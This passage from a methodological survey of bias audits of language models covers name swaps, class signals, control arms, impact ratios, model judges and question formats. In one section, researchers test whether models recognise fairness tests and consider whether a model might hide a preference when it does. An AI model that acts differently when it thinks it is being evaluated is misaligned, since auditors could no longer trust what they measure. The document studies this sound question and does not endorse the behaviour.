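The calculation with p assumed that a model that infers a lower class from a name therefore recommends a lower salary. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this assumption with surnames from Chile, where some surnames are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

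One part of the test measured association by having each model divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. GPT-5.4 Nano gave elite surnames 6 more points for high status than common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave them 62 more. The other part measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared under both kinds of surname.

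The decisions hardly reflected the large associations. For five of the eight models, including Gemini, the difference in decisions between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit Abdullah X set in advance. The results for the other three were imprecise or close to that limit.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the difference in decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this result doesn't rule out a real relationship. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. The profiles also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which limited how much the surname could influence the decisions. A surname could have more influence on the answer to a salary question that gives little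 other information.

Morla and colleagues' hiring results also do not show a penalty for inferred class. In four of their comparisons, the models ranked the groups more consistently than chance would explain, and White men's names had the lowest average score each time, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. A penalty for names that suggest a lower class would have lowered the Black names' scores instead. Such a penalty could still have narrowed the difference. With only five names per group, the researchers also could not separate the effect of the group from that of the particular names.

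An auditor can therefore use a pretest to find out whether a list of names signals class, but not to estimate how much of the gap between ethnic groups is due to class. To do that, the auditor needs the model's decisions on prompts that state class.

### Control arms

Even in a well-balanced set, prompts differ in ways the auditor did not intend. One name may be rarer than another, and adding a sentence about the parents makes a prompt longer. A *control arm* is an extra set of prompts in which the auditor changes nothing, or changes something that should not matter. It shows how much the answers vary when ethnicity and class stay the same.

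| Control arm | Example for the salary question | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | Send the same version again | Random variation |
| Irrelevant attribute | "His birthday is in March" or "in October" | A reaction to any change of detail |
| Rare word | An unusual name with no clear link to a group or class | A reaction to unfamiliar names |
| Matched length | A neutral sentence as long as the one about the parents | A reaction to extra text |
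| No name | Leave out the name | A reaction to the presence of a name |

Identical prompts can produce different answers. In the AgentFairBench experiments, Claude Haiku gave the same score to a repeated prompt 34.8% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, run locally at temperature zero, did so 97.3% of the time.

The auditor must measure the control arm in the same way as the groups. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of six random draws is on average 2.25 times that of two, so almost all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two. In their final data, 32 of 40 results exceeded the noise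 level under this faulty comparison, but only 10 did when they compared the six groups with six random draws.

The irrelevant attribute provides a baseline for comparison. If changing the user's birthday from March to October shifts the average recommendation by $1,000, a $1,000 gap between ethnic groups is weak evidence that the model responds to ethnicity in particular.

The rare-word arm is important because names differ in familiarity as well as class. The AgentFairBench volunteers rated the familiarity of Black names at 3.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for White names. Elite surnames are often rare, so Abdullah X added ten rare surnames with no known link to status. All eight models still associated the elite surnames with higher status than these ten, so rarity alone did not produce the association.

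Morla and colleagues controlled for prompt length when they tested whether asking a model to reason before deciding affected the disparity between groups. The request to reason adds 101 characters to the prompt, so they wrote a control instruction of 107 characters that did not ask for reasoning. The equivalent control for a detail about class is a sentence of similar length about something neutral, such as the user's commute.

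Including an arm without a name can expose a misleading comparison. In Abdullah X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to elite surnames (by 2.7 points), common ones (3.3) and rare ones (5.8) than it gave when no surname was shown. Comparing only common surnames with no surname would have made the result look like a penalty for ordinary origins.

### Fixed class and typical class

The auditor must also decide whether to keep class the same for both groups. Doing so shows whether a Black user and a White user of the same class get different answers. But real groups differ in class, and an auditor may want to know how answers differ between typical Black and White users. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) calls the first approach *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) and the second *mutatis mutandis* (with the other changes that go along with a change in ethnicity).

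Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, puts both into one framework and shows that a single randomised experiment can estimate either. In the notation of the salary example, where Ȳ is the average answer in a cell of the table and c is the class, they are:

fixed-class gap = Σ w(c) × [Ȳ(Black, c) − Ȳ(White, c)]

typical-class gap = Σ w_B(c) × Ȳ(Black, c) − Σ w_W(c) × Ȳ(White, c)

The weights w are the shares of the two classes. The first formula uses the same shares for both groups, and the second uses each group's own. The auditor can set these weights after collecting the answers, as long as every cell contains at least one answer. With equal weights for the two classes, the fixed-class gap in the invented example is −2. If 45% of Black users and 30% of White users were lower class (also invented figures), their averages would be 95.4 and 98.2 respectively, and the typical-class gap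 would be −2.8.

The name-only audit gave −5.5, which matches neither figure. It let class vary, but in the proportions the model inferred from the names, which may not resemble the real ones. Leavitt makes a similar point about names in general, that the person reading a name the researcher has chosen determines which traits besides ethnicity it brings to mind.

Whether a study fixes candidates' other traits or lets them vary with ethnicity can change its conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. The voters showed a detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were fixed.

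There are also intermediate options. Leavitt cites health care research that holds patients' medical needs fixed, because these justify different treatment, but lets socio-economic status vary with race, because it doesn't. Similarly, neither the user's ethnicity nor the parents' occupation should affect the salary a payroll clerk asks for, so the class gap of −6 or −8 is itself a fault in the advice. Separating the two effects helps a developer find out what the model is reacting to, but a Black user who gets a lower figure because the model inferred a poor background has still received worse advice.

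### The objection that ethnicity cannot vary alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the idea of an effect of race alone is confused. She starts from the widely shared view that racial categories are a product of history, including slavery, segregation and unequal access to schools and jobs. On this view, those inequalities are part of what it means to be Black or White in the United States, so an experimenter who tries to hold them fixed and change only race removes much of what race is.

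Her example is a pair of résumés that both list a high school diploma. Because American schools are segregated and unequal in quality, an employer may value the diploma differently depending on the applicant's race, so identical résumés do not make the applicants equivalent. The researcher could name a particular school, but a mostly White school and an integrated one would each suggest something different about a Black applicant. If the researcher managed to cancel every such association, only a physical sign such as skin colour would remain. Disliking that sign would be no different from disliking freckles, and would not explain why societies make laws against racial discrimination.

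Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials ought to receive the same treatment whatever their race. But she rejects the claim that audits do this by isolating a causal effect of race. She argues that calling a difference discriminatory always involves a moral judgement about how people should be treated, given what categories such as race mean in their society.

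One reply is that the experimenter only has to change the race that the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. Changing only perceived race avoids the problem that nobody can change a person's race, and it suits audits of models, which respond only to text. But it does not resolve the difficulty with the diploma, because a change in perceived race can also change how the reader interprets everything else on the page.

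Leavitt goes further and rejects the objection's assumption that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. He argues that researchers can choose whether to do so. Membership of a racial group depends on actual or presumed descent, so a Black person from a wealthy neighbourhood is unusual but still Black. Researchers can therefore compare people with the same traits or people with the traits typical of their groups, and both comparisons measure causal effects. Those who regard class as part of race have reason to prefer the second comparison, which they can still make with experiments.

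Crabtree and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide whether to match names on class. If discrimination works partly through the link between race and class, the class signal in a name is a "feature", and removing it would hide part of the discrimination. If the researcher wants to measure the response to race alone, the signal is a "bug", and the names need to match on class. Matching assumes that perceptions of race do not cause perceptions of class, an assumption Kohler-Hausmann disputes.

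Leavitt answers the claim that race cannot have a causal effect. An auditor can apply the argument by reporting all four cells of a factorial audit, so that readers can calculate whichever gap they consider relevant. The difficulty with the diploma remains, because a model may draw different conclusions from "his parents are surgeons" when the user is Jamal than when he is Greg, and the gap between them at the same stated class would include that difference. An auditor can check for this by showing the model each finished persona in a separate request and asking it to estimate the family's income.

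## Scoring decisions, numbers and written answers

Auditors have to turn each answer into a number before they can average the answers. This is easy for a "yes" or a salary. For a page of career advice, they must decide which features of the text to measure. An audit that counts only refusals may miss differences in tone or quality.

### Decisions and numbers

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap defined earlier is p(A) − p(B), where p is a group's share of "yes" answers. For numerical answers, such as salaries and pain ratings, it is Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B), where Ȳ is a group's mean answer.

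A model sometimes declines to decide. Dropping these refusals can distort the result, because if the model refuses one group more often, that group's remaining answers may come from easier cases. Auditors should therefore count refusals separately.

A gap in dollars is hard to compare with a gap on a five-point scale, so researchers often divide the difference in means by a standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. The result is *Cohen's d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some studies divide by the standard deviation of the answers, and others by that of the differences within pairs. If the answers vary equally in both groups and the two answers in a pair have a correlation of r, then:

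d (from differences within pairs) = d (from answers) / √(2(1 − r))

The two agree when r is 0.5. When r is 0.9, the paired version is 2.2 times as large for the same gap.

### Ratios of selection rates

Some audits divide the rates instead of subtracting them. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the measure:

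impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Employers must publish these ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, but the rule sets no minimum. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants, so a score just above the median counts the same as the highest score.

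A ratio depends heavily on how common selection is. In the 2004 employer experiment, the callback rate for Black-sounding names was 0.67 times the rate for White-sounding names, and in the 2022 experiment it was 0.92 times. The gaps were closer, at 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. For the shares of applicants who got no callback in 2004, the ratio is 0.97, while the difference is still 3.2 points.

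Ratios are also unstable for small categories. In the rule's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

A ratio under Local Law 144 can disagree with a matched-pair gap because it normally comes from the tool's records of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. Suppose that two companies each use a model to screen 100 White and 100 Black applicants for a job that requires a forklift licence. At the first company, the model selects everyone with a licence. At the second, it selects every licensed White applicant but only two-thirds of the licensed Black applicants. **These figures are invented.**

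| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with a licence | 60 | 50 |
| Black applicants with a licence | 40 | 75 |
| White applicants selected | 60 | 50 |
| Black applicants selected | 40 | 50 |
| **Impact ratio for Black applicants** | **0.67** | **1.00** |
| **Matched-pair gap for licensed profiles (Black minus White)** | **0** | **−33 points** |

The first company has a poor ratio even though changing the name never changes the decision. The second has a perfect ratio, but its model rejected 25 licensed Black applicants it would have selected if they had White-sounding names.

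Both measures are useful. If an employer requires a licence that the job does not need, the ratio can draw attention to a requirement that excludes more Black applicants, which a matched pair would miss because both members hold the same licence. The rule also allows test data when an employer has too few records of real applicants. If those data consist of matched profiles, the ratio and the gap use the same two rates, so they always show an advantage for the same group.

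### Measures for written answers

| Measure | How the auditor calculates it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of answers that decline all or part of the request | Poor help in the other answers |
| Length | Number of words | Whether the extra words are useful |
| Reading level | A formula based on the length of words and sentences, given as a US school grade | Whether simpler text is clearer or leaves something out |
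| Sentiment | A program scores the wording from negative to positive | Good advice in blunt words |
| Hedging | Words such as "might" and "perhaps" per 100 words | Whether the caution is justified |
| Quality rating | People or a second model score qualities such as accuracy or helpfulness | Qualities the raters do not notice |

All of these measures except quality ratings can come from simple programs that give the same score to the same text every time, but such programs do not assess the advice itself. "You could ask for $90,000" contains a hedging word and "Ask for $70,000" does not, though the first may be much better advice for the user. Auditors therefore often add a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the answers and rates or compares them. (Rating answers singly and ranking them side by side can give different results, which the next section covers.)

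### How OpenAI scored name swaps

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to apply name swaps and a model judge to real chats on a large scale. They studied 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent up to January 2024. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. To protect privacy, they had a model analyse these prompts and showed human raters only examples from public collections.

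The model matched prompts to 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and about 30% of the prompts it examined fitted one. For each prompt, the researchers drew two names at random from each group and generated an answer for each name, giving four pairs of answers for every comparison between two groups. To compare ethnicities, they used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and compared only names of the same gender.

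GPT-4o, the judge, then read the prompt and the two answers without knowing which group had received which. It had to say whether giving the first answer to, for example, a Black user and the second to a White user would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. To reduce the effect of order, the researchers asked again with the answers swapped and averaged the results. The final score is a difference:

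harmful-stereotype score = share of pairs that match a stereotype − share that match it in reverse

The subtraction removes pairs that match a stereotype by chance, as in the earlier example of project ideas for "ECE".

The researchers also recruited people online to judge answers from public chats. The gender test used 50 pairs. The table compares the average human rating with GPT-4o's.

| Groups compared | Correlation | Pairs where both saw the same direction |
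|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Black and White users | 0.76 | 74.0% |
| Asian and White users | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Hispanic and White users | 0.34 | 41.8% |

GPT-4o was therefore a good substitute for human raters on gender but a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. The percentages exaggerate the disagreement because many ratings were close to zero, where their direction meant little, but the correlation of 0.34 is also low. A small score from GPT-4o for Hispanic names is weak evidence that people would see no stereotype.

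On a random sample of chats, the gender score was below 0.1% for every model. Gender scores were highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Ethnicity scores were generally smaller than gender scores, except in travel, where they were slightly larger. GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's answers on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or ethnicity.

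The researchers then had GPT-4o look for any consistent difference, harmful or not, in 100,000 prompts. It judged the answer to the user with a Hispanic name to be longer in 50.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. With this many prompts, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small for a reader to notice. GPT-4o found no significant differences between the answers to Black and White users.

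GPT-4o mini's gender scores were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the profile text that users can write about themselves. At the time, outside researchers could not reproduce the memory feature exactly through the API, so an audit that relied on profile text might have understated the effect in ChatGPT. Outsiders also cannot rerun the original test, because the chats are private. That test did not cover class, and a test that changes only the name cannot detect differences caused by how people write or what they ask about.

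OpenAI still uses a version of this test. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes more than 600 prompts chosen because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, before making a request, and GPT-4o still judges the responses. OpenAI divides the result by ten because it considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about the same as its two predecessors or slightly better.

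This version compares only male and female names, so it provides no evidence about ethnicity. Prompts that exposed bias in an older model may also miss requests on which a newer model is biased. However, keeping the same judge helps because a change of judge could look like a change in the model.

### Differences in tone

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 (a version from early 2024) and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. They wrote 30 requests and sent each under eight identities, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The identities varied in age, gender and whether the user was born in the United States. This produced 240 answers per model, all in a fixed format of roughly 120 to 150 words.

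Neither model refused any request, even in part, but their tone varied. GPT-4's hedging score averaged 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women (paired d = 0.50, p = 0.012). Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men, at 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1 (paired d = 0.39, p = 0.047).

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average they report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, as it would be if they had counted hedging words per answer and averaged over 30 answers. If they did, the younger men got about one extra hedging word in every three answers.

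The evidence for these differences is weak. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model, a total of 224 tests, without correcting for the number of tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 tests would still have a p-value below 0.05. They also collected only one answer for each prompt and identity, so they could not measure how much the tone varies when the same prompt is repeated. They describe their findings as exploratory. The study did not vary ethnicity or class, but it shows that refusal rates are useless for comparing groups when a model never refuses.

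Abeliuk and colleagues tested class, though not in isolation, with Chilean names and questions in Spanish. They put each of 118 invented names before each of 27 requests for advice in nine areas, which gave 3,186 answers per model. Across the whole set, most differences were small and not significant. The clearest were in GPT-4o mini's answers about employment, which were more positive for users with high-status names (d = 0.48). Users with low-status names received more hedging (d = 0.23) but also more *boosters*, words such as "definitely" (d = 0.27). A model judge rated the answers to high-status users as more helpful (d = 0.26).

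Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that the extra hedges and boosters make the advice sound patronising. Word counts alone cannot show this, because hedges make advice sound less certain and boosters make it sound more certain. They scale d by the variation in the answers rather than in the differences within pairs, so their 0.48 is not on the same scale as the 0.50 in the career study.

The employment result comes from only three questions, about promotion, interviews and résumés. It was also the strongest result among the nine areas tested, and the researchers did not correct for testing all nine. Each combination of gender and status had just one first name (Byron for every low-status man), so the effect of status is mixed with the effect of those particular names. The low-status surnames were mostly Mapuche (an Indigenous people of Chile) or Eastern European, while the high-status surnames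 included those of Arab, Sephardic Jewish and old elite families. The gap could therefore reflect ethnicity as well as class.

The direction also depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 gave more positive answers to users with low-status names (d = 0.37), and Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in sentiment, hedging or boosters.

### Bias in the judge

A model judge can treat groups differently too. If its prompt shows that one answer was written for Jamal and another for Greg, a gap in the ratings may come from the judge rather than the model under audit. In an early version of their test, Eloundou and colleagues included the group that had received each answer in the prompt to GPT-4o. GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

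Auditors can also use matched prompts to test a model used as a judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labels answers as the work of a Black or a White writer and checks whether the verdict changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests a model that scores call-centre staff. The tests change the employee's name, for example from John to Sathya, and some also add phrases associated with the employee's background.

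Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six judges on 11 types of bias and found that they generally gave biased answers lower scores than clean ones. This suggests that judges can recognise bias in a text, but it does not show that they rate equally good answers equally when the user's ethnicity is visible.

The best protection is to hide the cue from the judge. Abeliuk and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder before the judges read the answers. The question needs the same treatment. If the user wrote in dialect, the judge should see a version in standard language. The auditor can then ask another model to guess the user's group from the edited text. If it guesses better than chance, a trace of the cue may remain, or the advice itself may differ between groups.

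The auditor can also attach different names to identical answers and send them to the judge. If the judge rates the same text 4.0 for Greg and 3.8 for Jamal, the 0.2 gap comes from the judge. Errors that depend on the name create a gap on average, while random errors only make a real gap harder to detect.

Hiding the cue can also hide part of the harm. If an answer begins "As a Black man, you should expect a lower offer", deleting the first phrase makes the advice look like ordinary caution. The auditor should therefore count mentions of the user's group before removing them.

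Checking a judge against people works only if the people agree with one another. Abeliuk and colleagues had three of their five raters score each of 198 answers. The helpfulness judge's scores correlated at 0.42 with the raters' average, but pairs of raters correlated with each other at only 0.15 on average. When people agree so little about what is helpful, a gap in helpfulness is hard to interpret. A checklist of facts that a complete answer must contain gives the judge and the raters something more definite to score.

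*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) avoids judges by measuring how well a model represents different names internally before it writes anything. This is useful because a model may store a common name as a single unit but split a rare one into several pieces. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally provide through an API.

### Unfair differences and useful tailoring

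Different answers are not always unfair. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot reliably tell someone's ethnicity or gender from their name, which is a reason to ignore such associations. But they also note that adapting answers to likely characteristics might help users on average.

Even if it does, the costs may fall on particular people. Suppose that a model guesses a user's background correctly 70% of the time, and that tailoring improves the answer by one point when the guess is right and worsens it by two when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points, but three users in ten get a worse answer because of their name. (These numbers are invented too.)

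The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose questions with the same right answer for everyone, as Tonneau and colleagues did. In one of Eloundou and colleagues' examples, a user asks "What is 44:4". Before its final stage of training, GPT-4o mini gave "Melissa" an answer about adults and infants and "Anthony" one about chromosomes. The released model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair like this does not demonstrate bias, but both users should clearly have been told 11 the first time.

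However, this leaves out questions where group membership matters. A Black user who asks what melanoma looks like needs to know that on dark skin it often appears on the palms, the soles or under the nails. An identical answer for everyone could omit this. Experts can instead write a separate standard for each version of the question, and the auditor can score each answer against its own standard:

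accuracy gap = average of { score(answer A, standard A) − score(answer B, standard B) }

Answers can differ without creating a gap in scores, as long as they are equally good for the people who receive them. The auditor should report the average scores as well as the gap, because two equally bad answers also have a gap of zero. Eloundou and colleagues make the same point with the example of a chatbot that never responds, which would have no name bias.

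Experts can agree on facts more easily than on values. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) distinguishes fairness tests based on facts from those based on values, and notes that one test, Difference-Awareness, contains both. Doctors can agree on where melanoma appears, but whether a chatbot should mention discrimination to a Black user who asks about salary negotiation is partly a question of values. An auditor who scores such answers should state which view of fairness the scores are based on.

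The user's aim also matters. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) uses a judge that gives a high bias score only when the user did not request the different treatment and the characteristic is irrelevant to the question. By this standard, a chatbot may suggest Mexican dishes to someone who asks for recipes like their grandmother's in Oaxaca, but it should not assume that everyone named José wants them.

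The same test applies to class. If a user earning $24,000 asks how to invest $1,000, advising them to build emergency savings first is a good use of the stated income. If the same user asks what an index fund is, their income doesn't justify a vaguer explanation.

Some details are harder to classify because they signal both status and relevant interests or experience. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". Giving this user and a cleaner identical career advice would ignore useful information. Abeliuk and colleagues consider separating the effect of status from legitimate adaptation an unsolved problem. An auditor can reduce the problem by varying the parents' occupations instead of the user's own, as in the earlier salary example.

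Auditors may also want to give more weight to more harmful differences. *HALF* (2025) weights results from different applications in the ratio 3:2:1 by severity of harm, and puts general-purpose chatbots in the lowest group on the grounds that their users can usually find other sources of information. This fits a chatbot that suggests films, but people also ask general-purpose chatbots about chest pain and job offers, so it makes more sense to weight their results by the question than by the type of product.

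## How the form of the question changes the result

An auditor can ask a model about the same applicants in several ways. Studies using different forms of question have reached opposite conclusions about whether models favour or penalise minorities, sometimes for the same model. Nearly all of this evidence comes from third-person audits.

| Form | Typical question | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
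| Rating | How high a priority is this application, from 1 to 5? | Difference in average rating |
| Yes or no | Should we interview this applicant? | Difference in the share of "yes" |
| Ranking | In what order would you put these four applicants? | Difference in average position |
| Choice | Which of these two applicants is better? | Difference in the share of choices |
| Allocation | How would you divide $10,000 among these four people? | Difference in average amount |

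Ratings, accept-or-reject decisions and forced choices can give different results even when the model's preferences stay the same. Suppose a model very slightly prefers Greg to an equally qualified Jamal. If it rates them in whole numbers, it may give both a 4. If it decides whether to accept each one and the standard is low, it will accept both. But if it has to choose one, it may pick Greg every time. Showing several people in one prompt also adds influences that are absent when each is rated alone, such as the order in which they appear.

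### Rating and ranking requests for aid

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assess 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The claimants' names signalled their ethnicity and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points, Hispanic claimants 0.06 points and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than White claimants.

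When the same models ranked several requests, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White claimants, or about one place lower in every fifteen lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions lower, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. Lukk used ratings only for single requests and rankings only for groups of requests, so the reversal could come either from ranking instead of rating or from seeing the other claimants.

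In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. Some lists were *transparent*, with requests that were identical except for the names. Others were *disguised* by giving each name a different story, so that the list did not look like a test of bias. In transparent lists that varied ethnicity, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised lists, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

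Part of that rise may be random variation. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Equal splitting removes those differences along with any bias.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests in total to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They took 12 invented applications for each domain from AgentFairBench and paired each with the 40 full names Lukk had used, five for each combination of ethnicity and gender. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked lists of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran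 allowed ties.

Their disguised lists contained four applications of different quality. To keep ethnicity separate from both quality and position, they used an arrangement called a Graeco-Latin square, as Lukk had done. One such square looks like this, with the numbers standing for four applications:

| List | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
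| 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four lists, each group appears once in each position and once with each application. No single list contains a matched pair, but the groups' averages are still comparable.

As a control, the researchers also built placebo lists in which all four names came from the same ethnicity and gender. They divided these names into pretend groups and measured the gaps between the groups. Since the groups had no real difference in ethnicity or gender, any gap had to come from chance or from a fault in the design.

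Before collecting answers, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their primary test whether the hiring gap between Black and White applicants differed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is too wide to exclude a reversal as small as Lukk's. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four group contrasts in three domains and three question forms, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applications. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, a difference well within random variation.

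A null result means little if the audit could not have detected a realistic gap. The table shows the *minimum detectable effect* for Black and White applicants, which is the smallest true gap that the audit would find 80% of the time. The last row gives the effects from Lukk's study that the researchers wanted to rule out.

| | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
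| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |
| **Lukk's effect** | **0.090** | **0.067** |

The ranking figure for hiring includes 600 extra lists, which Vohra and Ravikiran added after their first 150 gave an imprecise result. With all 750 lists, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions higher than White applicants. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude a gap of a stated size, ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. The ranking results for lending and triage are much less precise, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone unnoticed.

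In all three domains, the ratings are precise enough to rule out an advantage of 0.090 points, but a smaller one may exist. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. These gaps are in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and testing whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, one of 0.25 at 0.19, and one of 0.10 at 0.08, though the interval for the smallest gap included zero. The check therefore worked for gaps much larger than the ones in dispute. It tested only the analysis, and the researchers did not measure whether the models associated the names with the intended groups.

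They also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. The estimates had the same directions as before (0.193 rating points in favour of Black claimants and 0.064 positions against Asian claimants), but both intervals included zero. Something in the aid requests may therefore matter. Perhaps Lukk's stories described roughly equal need, while the applications in the new lists deliberately differed in quality. A slight preference for a name can decide the result only when the cases are otherwise close.

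### When the model recognises the test

In the new study, the models gave the candidates equal ranks in every transparent list. They also did so in every list where the four candidates shared an ethnicity and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models had recognised a test of racial bias and were hiding a preference. They never gave equal ranks in the disguised or placebo lists.

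A list of identical applications cannot reveal a model's preference, because a tie is the correct answer whether or not the model would favour someone when candidates are close but not identical. Forbidding ties does not help much, because the model then has to order identical candidates arbitrarily, and their position in the list may decide the result. In Lukk's study, the instructions required a strict order, but models still gave tied ranks in 6.8% of transparent lists that varied ethnicity, compared with 0.06% of disguised ones.

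To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. They asked once with five options, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and once as an open question. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as such a test.

| Type of list | With options | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent, ethnicity varies | 100% | 89% |
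| Transparent, hobby or neighbourhood varies | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, ethnicity varies | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The placebo lists contain no ethnic contrast, so the 74% is a false-alarm rate. Offering "fairness test" as an option evidently prompts models to select it. The open question probably better shows what models notice unprompted. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored these answers with an unvalidated keyword rule.

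When an auditor puts both members of a matched pair into one prompt, the model may recognize a fairness test. Sending the prompts in separate requests avoids this problem, because a model that sees only Jamal's application cannot tell that Greg's is identical. When asked the open question, none of the models described a single application as a fairness test.

### The effect of being first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest ethnic or gender gap in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. These data show that an unbalanced order could easily create a false gap of the size auditors look for, although the difference between the two figures is too uncertain to establish that list order matters more than ethnicity or gender.

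Position has a larger effect when a model must choose between two people. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found that 20 models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time in decisions such as promotions and loans. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, a model with this habit and no interest in ethnicity would appear to favour White candidates by 14.4 percentage points. The remedy is to use both orders equally often:

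share choosing A = ½ × [share choosing A when A is first + share choosing A when A is second]

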